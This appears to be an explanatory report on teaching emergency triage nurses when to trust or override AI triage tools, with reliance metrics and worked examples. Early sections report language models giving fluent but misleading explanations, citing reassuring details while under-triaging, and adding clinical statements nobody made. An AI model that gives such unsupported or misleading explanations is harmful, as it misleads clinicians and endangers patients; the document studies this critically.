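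A triage tool can become less accurate when a department's patients change. If a neighbouring hospital closes, for example, its nursing-home residents may start coming to a department whose tool was trained on younger patients, and the tool's risk estimates may be too low for many of them. Triage nurses are well placed to notice this. The course should tell them whom to alert, and to check low-urgency recommendations for the new group in the meantime. Nurses who change hospitals face a similar problem. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes TriageGO's algorithms as site-specific, so two hospitals can have the same screen but different models.

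After a software update, a nurse's usual corrections to the tool's ratings can become errors. For example, a nurse who has learned that the tool rates feverish children one level too high may routinely move them down. If the manufacturer corrects the fault and nobody tells her, she will under-triage those children.

A triage tool's accuracy can change even if its underlying model does not. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 patients in Hong Kong, first with instructions alone and then with access to local triage guidelines and past cases. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 80.2%, and over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. A nurse used to discounting the first version's high-urgency recommendations would have needed to stop doing so when using the second.

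Language models add the risk of a fluent but false explanation. In one ChatGPT Health case, a 36-year-old had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. A poor breathing test and raised carbon dioxide pointed to approaching respiratory failure. The tool chose too low an urgency level in 28 of 32 answers, and several explanations made this wrong advice more persuasive by citing a true and reassuring detail, that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

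Explanations can also include things nobody said. Zhu and colleagues had models explain the triage level to the patient and checked each clinical statement against the conversation. The conversation supported 66% of the statements from GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on this measure, and 44% of those from Claude Fable 5. An unsupported statement can still be correct, but a nurse should check it with the patient before relying on it. She should also look for what the explanation leaves out, such as the carbon dioxide result.

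### Why a general AI course is not enough

Later tests do not support a single rule about chatbots' triage errors, although early tests suggested that chatbots over-triage. *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025), a press release from the European Society for Emergency Medicine, reported that ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model by then, put 29% of cases in the most urgent category, compared with 9% for doctors.

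*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 527 cases that each had a clear answer, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now". *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) used patients' questions about breathing problems. Each row of the table compares two models on the same task.

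| Study | Task | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aygun and colleagues | Recognise urgent children | GPT-4o missed 17% | Grok 3 missed 2% but over-triaged 36% of all children |
| Nedos and colleagues | Predict admission | GPT-5 Instant missed over 75% of admissions | Qwen 3 missed about 21% but wrongly predicted admission for about 43% of the other patients |
| Linzmayer and colleagues | Choose one of four urgency levels | GPT-5-mini under-triaged 16.5% and over-triaged 5.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash under-triaged 4.2% and over-triaged 25.1% |
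| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* | Advise on high-risk breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% | Grok 4.1 under-triaged 22% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Assign an ESI level from a finished conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol under-triaged 37.3% | GLM-4.7-Flash under-triaged 62.1% |

Figures from different rows cannot be compared, because the patients, scales and reference standards differ. For example, the 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol does not show that it is worse than the older GPT-4o, because it had only a simulated conversation and was scored against triage levels that staff had recorded after seeing the patient.

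Nurses need to know how the tool gives its answers as well as which model it uses, because the same model can under-triage more often in one format than in another. In the AcuityBench test, Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged 7.1% of cases when it had to pick one of four levels and 25.6% of the same cases when it answered in its own words. All 12 models under-triaged more often in free conversation than when they picked a level. A hospital that switched from a menu of levels to a chat window would therefore need to revise its course.

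None of these tests included a nurse who made the final decision, and several concerned advice to the public. Their results cannot be used to predict how a hospital's own product will perform, especially one like TriageGO, which is not a language model. They show, however, that a nurse trained to expect over-triage could be badly prepared for the next tool. A general course can still teach what sensitivity means and why people over-rely on software. Information about a tool's error pattern has to come from tests of the installed version, preferably on the hospital's own patients. Laboratory experiments have examined whether telling people about an error pattern improves their decisions.

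### How much technical detail to teach

Clinicians new to an AI tool seem to want the kind of information they would want about a new colleague. In "Hello AI" (2019), Cai and colleagues studied 21 pathologists using an experimental tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know its strengths and limitations, what its developers had optimised it for, and its general tendencies, such as whether it leaned towards caution. They compared this with what they learn about colleagues whom they ask for a second opinion. The tool is now dated and pathologists have more time than triage nurses, but most of this information would also help a nurse decide how far to rely on a recommendation.

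Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, asked a mixed panel at Geneva's university hospitals what they would need to know before accepting AI in care. Of the participants, 84% rated the ability to request human review as essential. The factors behind a decision, the training data and the model's confidence were each rated essential by 68%. Participants thought triage was the riskiest of five uses of AI, which ranged from a public chatbot to treatment advice.

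The researchers then briefed participants for up to 20 minutes on how methods for explaining AI work and where they fall short. Participants' demands changed by at most 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The panel was small and self-selected, only 11 of its original 31 members were health professionals, and the study recorded what participants said they wanted, not what they did at a triage desk. Bjelogrlic and colleagues caution that a longer briefing might have had more effect. Still, the result gives no reason to spend scarce course time on how explanation methods work.

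Nurses don't need to know that TriageGO combines many decision trees, because knowing this wouldn't change how they treat any patient. Training data matter to them only insofar as they show which kinds of patients were rarely included. Nurses also need enough arithmetic to understand why most flags can be false even when sensitivity is high, which is easier to teach with patient counts, as in the Istanbul example, than with formulas.

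## How to decide when the nurse and the tool disagree

A nurse who knows her tool's weak points may still be unsure what to do when she would put a patient in level 2 and the tool assigns level 3. A course can teach her a fixed routine for such cases. Researchers have tested some steps of this routine, mostly outside triage, while others rest only on expert advice and clinical common sense.

| Step | What the nurse does | Basis |
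|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess | Examines the patient and enters a provisional category | Experiments, with mixed results |
| 2. Look | Opens the recommendation and the reasons given for it | Follows from step 1 |
| 3. Explain | Works out what could account for the difference | Expert advice and a theoretical model |
| 4. Check | Rereads the entries and repeats doubtful measurements | Expert advice |
| 5. Ask | Calls a colleague if the disagreement persists | Experiments with lay people |
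| 6. Decide | Weighs the remaining risk and assigns a category | Probability theory |
| 7. Record | Notes the reason | Expert advice |

### The steps and the evidence for them

The nurse sees that the 71-year-old man with abdominal pain is grey and breathing hard, and she enters level 2 before opening the tool's recommendation. She does this so that the recommendation doesn't influence what she notices. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments, which found that people who see the AI recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, but over-rely on it more often.

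*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether clinicians should see an AI tool's output before or after making their own diagnosis. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the tool's output from the start, and eight had to record their own diagnoses first. When the tool flagged a finding, those who saw its output from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. On the findings with the most dependable reference standard, those who diagnosed first were more accurate when the tool was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The tool was right about 94% of all findings, so the two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 90% for those who diagnosed first and 91% for the others. The study was too small to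 show whether differences of this size were real.

Experiments with lay people also conflict. According to Fogliato and colleagues, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when they decided first, but two other experiments found little or no benefit. Choosing a provisional category before seeing the tool's advice therefore offers some protection against bad advice, but also leads nurses to reject some good advice. It is probably more justified at triage than in radiology, because the nurse can see things that are not entered into the tool.

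The nurse now opens the tool's recommendation, which is level 3, and looks for the reason it differs from her level 2. The tool may have lacked something she saw, or she may have missed something in the patient's record. An entry may be wrong, or the tool may define urgency differently from the triage scale. If none of these fits, she and the tool have probably weighed the same facts differently. The tool's inputs don't include this man's colour or the effort of his breathing, which supports her level 2. If the screen had listed a heart condition she didn't know about, she would have had reason to reconsider.

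*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes that this step should prevent. A doctor may count a test result twice because the recommendation already takes it into account, or may trust a recommendation that leaves out something important about the patient. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether looking for an explanation helps.

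Checking the inputs involves asking what a reading means for this patient as well as whether someone typed it correctly. In *Assessments Under Pressure*, an interview study of 11 British triage nurses, the less experienced nurses often took vital signs at face value when entering them into a scoring system, while more experienced nurses compared them with what was normal for the patient. One said that slightly low blood pressure might not worry her in someone who was very fit or on dialysis. The opposite could be true of the man with abdominal pain. If his blood pressure is usually high, a slightly low reading is more worrying than it appears.

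If the disagreement remains, the nurse asks a colleague. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which online participants used an AI tool to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. When a second opinion appeared with every case, participants followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI model. In the third experiment, participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the tool. These results modestly support asking a colleague about unresolved disagreements rather than every patient. The colleague should ideally look at the patient before hearing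 the triage category chosen by the nurse or the tool.

Hospitals can also organise the second opinion in advance. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues describe one example, Sepsis Watch, in their 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. This warning system sends its alerts to a rapid response nurse, with a set path for escalation. Patients got antibiotics sooner under this arrangement, but this cannot be credited to the nurse's review alone.

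A course shouldn't rely on nurses to sense when they need help. Among the veterinary radiologists, those who decided first were less likely to want a colleague's view when they disagreed with the tool. For critical findings that they saw but the tool did not flag, they wanted a colleague's view in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group. A hospital could instead require a second opinion whenever an unexplained disagreement crosses the line between levels 2 and 3.

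The last step, recording the reason, has a precedent. *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes a triage system for chemical incidents in which nurses agree or disagree with the recommendation and give a reason if they disagree. That design makes agreeing quicker, which could encourage over-reliance. Asking for a reason after every initial disagreement, even when the nurse then accepts the recommendation, would be fairer. A short list of reasons, such as "patient's appearance" or "history not in the record", would keep this quick.

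### How far a recommendation should change the nurse's estimate

Suppose a tool flags patients as critically ill with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A nurse sees a woman with a cough and a fever and puts her risk of critical illness at 5%. Of 1,000 patients like her, 50 are critically ill and 950 are not. The tool flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950. So 40 of the 135 flagged patients are critically ill, and a flag should raise the nurse's estimate from 5% to about 30%. Of the 865 patients without a flag, ten are critically ill, so the absence of a flag should lower the estimate to about 1%.

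The man with abdominal pain worries her more, and she puts his risk at 40%. Of 1,000 patients like him, 400 are critically ill, and the tool misses 80 of them. It correctly leaves 540 of the other 600 unflagged. So about 13% of the patients without a flag (80 of 620) are critically ill. The lack of a flag is some reassurance, but a 13% risk is still good reason to keep him in level 2.

| Nurse's own estimate | After a flag | After no flag |
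|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 40% | 84% | 13% |

The same calculation is shorter in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of critical illness by eight (80% divided by 10%), and no flag divides them by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). Nurses don't need to do either calculation at the desk. Working through a few patients in class should show them that the same recommendation can justify different decisions.

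These figures assume that the tool's recommendation is independent of the evidence behind the nurse's own estimate, which is rarely true at triage. Suppose she puts a patient's risk at 5% based on his complaint alone, then raises it to 30% because he has a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The tool then flags him because of the same two readings. If she treats the flag as new evidence, her estimate rises to 77%. But if the flag depends entirely on readings she has already counted, her estimate should stay at 30%. In practice, a tool may weigh the readings better than she can, so the right estimate lies somewhere between the two.

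The absence of a flag is also less reassuring when the nurse and the tool rely on the same evidence. If the nurse's 40% estimate for the man with abdominal pain already accounts for his normal temperature and oxygen level, and the tool doesn't flag him because of those same readings, then 13% is too low. Their agreement is less reassuring too, since the same normal pulse may have misled both.

TriageGO and the nurse probably rely on much of the same information, because most of the inputs listed in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* are things the nurse has just measured or asked about. Amin and colleagues model what happens when people treat such overlapping evidence as independent. In their model, a tool helps only if the benefit of the information it adds outweighs the harm from the errors people make in combining it with their own. When the overlap is small, people who count the shared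 information twice still do better with the tool. When it is moderate, a weak tool makes their decisions worse, and only a better one helps. When it is large, the decision is best left to either the person or the tool alone.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians double-count. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists overlooked the overlap between the predictions and their own information, but they also gave the predictions too little weight. A course that taught nurses only to discount the tool could therefore make under-reliance worse. Better advice is to look at the reasons on the screen. If they include something the nurse had not considered, she should be ready to change her assessment a lot, and if they repeat her own reasons, only a little.

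### Base rates and biased advice

These calculations depend heavily on the nurse's starting estimate, and people are often bad at forming one. One error is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common a condition is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast screening, where only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, a figure that surprises many doctors.

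Their own experiment tested how biased advice affects such judgements. Forty-six British adults, mostly without medical expertise, read lists of symptoms and decided whether each invented patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They knew that colds were very common in Europe and dengue very rare. Each participant made 120 diagnoses, first alone and then with advice. Half the advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of the three diseases, and half from a model trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

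Participants seemed to notice that something was wrong with the biased model, and they were less likely to take its advice, whether it was right or wrong. When they started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced model. When they started with a correct answer and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced model.

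Yet they chose dengue more often after seeing the biased model's advice, and as the trials went on, they chose dengue more often even before seeing the advice. With the balanced model, dengue answers became less common over time. The researchers interpret this as biased advice strengthening base-rate neglect, though they accept that anchoring could explain part of it. They changed this part of the analysis after registering their plan, so this finding is more tentative than the result on switching.

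The participants were not nurses, and no hospital would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. Even so, the drift suggests that the first step of the routine, entering a category before seeing the recommendation, may not fully protect a nurse's judgment. It keeps that recommendation from influencing her, but the few hundred she saw earlier may already have changed what she thinks is common. A hospital can counter this by regularly telling nurses how many patients with a given complaint turned out to be critically ill.

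### The rule "accept upgrades freely, question downgrades"

One simple rule is to accept any recommendation that is more urgent than the nurse's own category and question any that is less urgent. The rule is appealing because it is quick to teach and because missing an emergency usually does more harm than moving a patient up the queue unnecessarily.

A rule of accepting every flag reduces under-triage. Among 1,000 patients whose risk the nurse puts at 5%, she would move up 40 critically ill patients whom she would otherwise have given a lower priority. She would also move up 95 who are not critically ill, or about two for each one who is. Among 1,000 patients whose risk she puts at 1%, the figures are eight and 99, or about 12 for each one. This may be acceptable in a quiet department, but in a crowded one the extra patients delay the critically ill patients the rule was meant to help.

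The downside of accepting every upgrade also depends on the tool. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* covers AI tools that over-triaged between 8% and 29% of cases and under-triaged between 2% and 17.2%. If nurses accepted every upgrade from a tool that over-triages 29% of cases, level 2 would quickly fill. False alarms can also wear out staff, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that frequent ones reduce clinicians' trust and slow their responses.

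Even without a tool, nurses over-triage far more often than they under-triage, both in the Californian hospitals and elsewhere. In *The effectiveness of the South African Triage Toll use*, an expert panel at a hospital in Botswana judged that nurses had over-triaged 28% of patients and under-triaged 8.6%. A tool can correct over-triage only by recommending a less urgent category, so nurses who resist every downgrade lose that benefit.

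The radiologists in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) did roughly the opposite of what the rule requires. The study followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI tool to check more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it found no clot, but only 84% when it found one. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second.

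The radiologists may have been sensible to agree so often with the tool's negative findings, but the study only compared them with the tool and did not have an independent verdict on every scan. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cannot tell whether rejections fell because of learning or automation bias. The figures suggest that clinicians may question an alarm more readily than a reassurance. If triage nurses behave the same way, they will need more practice with the second half of the rule than with the first.

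A narrower version of the rule would keep much of the protection with fewer drawbacks. When the tool moves a patient up to level 1 or 2, the nurse looks at the patient again, repeats the vital signs and accepts the upgrade unless she finds a specific reason not to. When the tool would move a patient down from level 2, she keeps the patient at level 2 until she finds an explanation for the disagreement. Between levels 3, 4 and 5, where a mistake is usually less dangerous, she treats upgrades and downgrades alike. This version is a reasonable starting point for a course, but a hospital would need to check how it affects the number of patients rated too high and too low. Neither version helps when the nurse and the tool both underrate a patient's urgency.

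### Time pressure and anchoring

One objection to the routine is that nurses don't have time for it. For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 nurses at two Shanghai hospitals, where triage has to take three to five minutes. One nurse recalled a series of pop-up windows that held her up while five or six patients joined the queue. The British nurses said they shortened their assessments when the department was busy, and several worried that they missed cues as a result. They also spent time moving patients and looking after people in the waiting room.

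Recording a first judgement may add less time than nurses expect. The veterinary radiologists who decided first averaged 189 seconds per image, and those who did not averaged 191. However, individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Those who decided first also rated the tool lower for speeding up their work, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. A hospital should expect complaints about the extra step even if it adds little time.

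The rest of the routine applies only when the nurse and the tool disagree. In the example above, the tool would flag about one in seven of the patients whose risk the nurse put at 5%. Skipping the routine during busy periods would be a mistake, because the tool may influence nurses most then. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that an AI tool's advice influenced their estimates more under time pressure. On the busiest shifts, a nurse could at least enter her own category first and reread the vital signs before accepting a downgrade.

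People who decide before seeing the tool's answer can also hold too firmly to their first judgement. The veterinary radiologists who decided first changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the tool disagreed, although the tool was more accurate than they were. The pathologists, however, moved on average about halfway from their first estimate to the tool's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests that confidence is one reason people differ, since its participants gave an AI recommendation less weight when they were more confident in their first view. An overconfident nurse may therefore gain little from a tool's good advice.

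Being willing to change one's mind doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI system's suggestions. They used the suggestions to correct some of their mistakes, but occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Looking for an explanation and checking the inputs should help a nurse avoid both keeping a wrong view and abandoning a correct one, because she has to find a reason for either choice, but this still needs testing.

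### Accountability for overrides

Nurses may also feel that overriding a tool is legally risky. Jiang and colleagues point out that nurses remain accountable for the final category whether or not they follow the tool. The Shanghai nurses who had used an AI triage tool were allowed to change the category it assigned, but had no clear rules about when to do so. Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may follow the tool because they lack experience, while senior nurses hesitate to change its category for fear of a dispute. This is the researchers' interpretation, because they did not observe the nurses' decisions.

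These nurses did not feel safe following the tool either. One asked who would be responsible if she did exactly what the system said and the patient was treated too late. The British nurses had a similar worry, and described easing their anxiety by choosing a more urgent category than the patient needed. Fear of blame can therefore lead to either over-reliance or over-triage, depending on the nurse.

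A hospital can reduce this fear with a written policy that lets nurses override the tool in either direction and judges them on what they could have known at the time. Recording the reason for an override then helps the nurse, because it documents what she observed that was not in the tool's data. How much this record would protect her in court depends on local law, so instructors should not promise that it will. If reviewers look only at overrides, nurses will learn to agree with the tool to avoid scrutiny.

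The British nurses relied heavily on colleagues when they were unsure, but said this support weakened when the department was short-staffed. A hospital that tells nurses to seek a second opinion therefore has to name someone on every shift who is free to give one.

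## How to measure calibrated reliance

If a nurse enters a triage category before seeing the tool's recommendation and then makes a final decision, the record will contain her first category, the tool's category and her final category. With these and the correct category from a reference standard, an evaluator can calculate all the common measures of reliance, though some of these measures can make a harmful course look successful.

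### Why the agreement rate misleads

The agreement rate is the share of decisions in which the nurse's final category matches the tool's. It is easy to calculate because a hospital doesn't need to know which category was right for any patient, but for the same reason it doesn't measure whether nurses were right to agree with the tool.

Suppose two nurses triage the same 40 patients, and the tool is correct about 30 of them. Nurse A overrides three correct recommendations and seven wrong ones. Nurse B overrides ten correct recommendations and no wrong ones.

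| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 27 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 75% |
| Correct final categories | 34 of 40 (85%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Nurse A does better than the tool, while nurse B would have done better by accepting all of its recommendations. A manager could not see this difference from their agreement rates alone.

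The example assumes that a nurse who overrides a wrong recommendation always chooses the right category. This is certain only when there are two categories. If nurse A chose the right category in only four of her seven justified overrides, her accuracy would be 77.5%, barely better than the tool's 75%. Evaluators should therefore count justified overrides and correct final categories separately.

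*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can vary at a given agreement rate when decisions have two options. If a tool is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, the person's accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. For the 40 patients above, the paper's formula gives a range of 50% to 100%, so nurse B's accuracy was the lowest possible at her agreement rate. A nurse who overrode ten recommendations at random would average 62.5% accuracy.

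A low agreement rate can still be informative if the hospital knows its tool's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when a tool is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations must do worse than the tool alone.

### What the nurse thought before she saw the advice

Scoring right and wrong recommendations separately solves much of the problem. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the nurse follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that she overrides. Nurse A has an over-reliance rate of 30% and an under-reliance rate of 10%, while nurse B's rates are 100% and 33%.

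These two rates do not show whether the tool influenced the nurse. A nurse who never looks at the tool's recommendations but chooses the right category for 85% of her patients will still match most of the right recommendations and few of the wrong ones. Her reliance will appear calibrated although she does not rely on the tool.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use the person's answers both before and after the advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the tool was right, and is the share in which the person changed to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the tool was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

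Suppose nurse A's first category was correct for 22 of the 30 patients the tool got right. She changed five of her eight mistakes to the tool's category and kept the other three. Of the ten patients the tool got wrong, her first category was correct for eight, and she kept it for seven of them. For the other two, she had made the same mistake as the tool. The table includes the switch rate, as defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

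| Measure | Formula | Nurse A |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final categories that match the tool's ÷ all decisions | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the tool's category ÷ initial disagreements | 6 ÷ 16 = 37.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations | 3 ÷ 30 = 10% |
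| RAIR | Changes from a wrong category to the tool's right one ÷ cases where the nurse was first wrong and the tool right | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% |
| RSR | Right first categories kept ÷ cases where the nurse was first right and the tool wrong | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% |

The tool changed nurse A's answer from right to wrong only once. In her other two cases of over-reliance, she had already made the mistake on her own, and she needs clinical teaching to avoid such mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out of both RSR and RAIR because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on herself. The nurse who never looks at the screen would have an RSR of 100% but a RAIR of 0%, so a good result requires both to be high.

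Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With advice alone, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. When the screen also highlighted the words behind the AI model's answer, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR barely changed, at 69%. Participants had become more willing to accept right advice, but not much more willing to accept wrong advice. The rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant, and participants were still not clearly more accurate with advice than without it.

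RAIR and RSR have drawbacks for evaluating a course. Each of nurse A's scores rests on eight cases, so one different decision would change it by 12.5 percentage points. The measures are therefore better suited to comparing groups than to passing or failing one nurse. Training can also change which cases count towards the scores. If a course improves nurses' first answers, the mistakes that remain may be on the hardest cases, and this alone could give trained nurses a lower RAIR.

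RAIR and RSR leave out some triage errors. If the nurse first enters level 4, the tool recommends level 3 and the right answer is level 2, the case counts towards neither measure. The measures still work with more than two options, as von Felten and colleagues showed by applying them to a choice between three diseases.

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice may also change how they use it. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people classified everyday images. Those who had to answer first followed the advice less often and were less accurate than those who saw it from the start. A test that asks for a first category is therefore most realistic for nurses who also enter one at work.

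*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants gave an answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, so researchers know little about how the measures perform with professionals.

### Better judgement or more scepticism

A nurse may override more wrong recommendations after a course because she has become better at recognising them, or because she now overrides more recommendations, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Psychologists have long used it to study tasks such as noticing a faint sound, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

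In this approach, the hit rate (H) is the share of right recommendations that the nurse follows, and the false alarm rate (F) is the share of wrong ones that she follows. Two formulas combine them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The first result, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the nurse tells right recommendations from wrong ones. It is zero if she follows both equally often. The second, c, measures her general tendency to accept advice (negative values) or reject it (positive values).

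Nurse A follows 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, so her d′ is 1.81 and c is −0.38. The formulas fail for nurse B, who followed every wrong recommendation, because z is infinite at 100%. A common correction adds half a case to the number followed and one case to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, used it for rates of 0% or 100%. Correcting both nurses' rates this way gives a d′ of 1.7 for nurse A and −1.3 for nurse B. The negative value means nurse B follows wrong advice more readily than right advice.

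The results depend on whether the evaluator includes cases in which the nurse and the tool agreed from the start. If the evaluator counts only the cases in which nurse A initially disagreed with the tool, H equals her RAIR and F equals 100% minus her RSR. Her d′ is then 1.47, and her c changes from −0.38 to +0.42. The sign of c changes because she usually ends up agreeing with the tool overall, but tends to keep her own category when they disagree at first.

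In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a stronger version of this tendency in ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When AI advice contradicted people's first answers, they adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to take it, given that the AI models were right 77% of the time. A course that only made these people more sceptical would probably have lowered their accuracy.

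Overall accuracy can hide a change in how much evidence people need to make a decision. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two ways of using AI to help analysts decide whether to confirm a suspect. Accuracy was similar in both, but participants who received recommendations needed less evidence to confirm a suspect. In triage, a similar change could move many patients into more urgent categories without changing the total number of errors much.

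### How training can backfire

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time. Before a course, nurses accept 95% of its right recommendations and override 40% of its wrong ones. Afterwards, they override 60% of the wrong ones but accept only 85% of the right ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 patients, again assuming that nurses who override a wrong recommendation choose the right category.

| | Before the course | After the course |
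|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 855 of 900 | 765 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct final categories | 895 (89.5%) | 825 (82.5%) |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| c | −0.95 | −0.39 |

The nurses catch 20 more of the tool's errors but reject 90 more of its correct recommendations. The change in c shows that they have become more sceptical, and the slight fall in d′ that they are no better at telling which recommendations are wrong.

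The course could still do more good than harm if catching an error is worth more than 4.5 times as much as keeping a correct recommendation (90 divided by 20). This threshold depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool were right only 75% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would catch 50 more errors and lose 75 correct recommendations, so the threshold would be 1.5.

The mix of cases in a test can therefore make a harmful course look helpful. Schemmer and colleagues made half of their advice wrong, which is an efficient way to collect enough errors to study. In a test with that mix, the nurses in the example would appear to improve from 67.5% to 72.5%. To estimate accuracy at work, the evaluator has to weight the two rates by how often the tool is right in practice:

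accuracy = p × share of right recommendations accepted + (1 − p) × share of wrong recommendations overridden

Here p is the tool's accuracy, 0.9 in the example. This correction does not remove every effect of an artificial mix, because nurses who notice that half the advice is wrong may trust the tool less than they would at work.

### Choosing the reference standard

All these measures except the agreement and switch rates need a reference standard. The simplest choice is the patient's outcome, such as admission to intensive care. Hospitals already record outcomes, but the triage decision can affect them. If a nurse rightly moves a patient up to level 2 and prompt treatment keeps him out of intensive care, the evaluator may count her override as an error.

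Judging reliance against outcomes can also favour the tool if its developers trained it to predict those outcomes. For example, an evaluator who used admission as the standard for TriageGO could count a nurse's correct use of ESI as under-reliance, because ESI is based on expected resource use, not admission.

A panel of experienced triage nurses and doctors can apply the same scale the nurse used. They should see only what was available at triage and not know what the nurse or the tool decided, since the tool's category could influence them too. If they work from written notes, they will miss signs such as grey skin or laboured breathing. They could instead watch a video, or a second nurse could assess the patient at the same time.

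Even a good panel's mistakes can have a large effect on measured reliance when the tool is usually right. Suppose the tool is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and the panel chooses the wrong category for 5% of patients, whether or not the tool was right. The panel would then mark 45 right recommendations as wrong. These would make up nearly a third of the tool's apparent errors, alongside the 100 real ones. A nurse who accepted every right recommendation and caught every real error would still seem to follow nearly a third of the tool's wrong advice.

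For a training test, evaluators can reduce this problem by using only cases on which the panel members agreed independently, though these may be easier than ordinary cases. An audit of real patients has to include the doubtful cases, but it could count either category as correct where the panel was divided between two neighbouring ones.

### Giving more weight to under-triage

Over-reliance and under-reliance can each endanger an urgent patient.

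| | Final category not urgent enough | Final category too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse follows wrong advice | The tool puts a level 2 patient in level 3 and the nurse accepts | The tool puts a level 4 patient in level 2 and the nurse accepts |
| Nurse overrides right advice | The nurse moves a level 2 patient down to level 3 | The nurse moves a level 4 patient up to level 2 |

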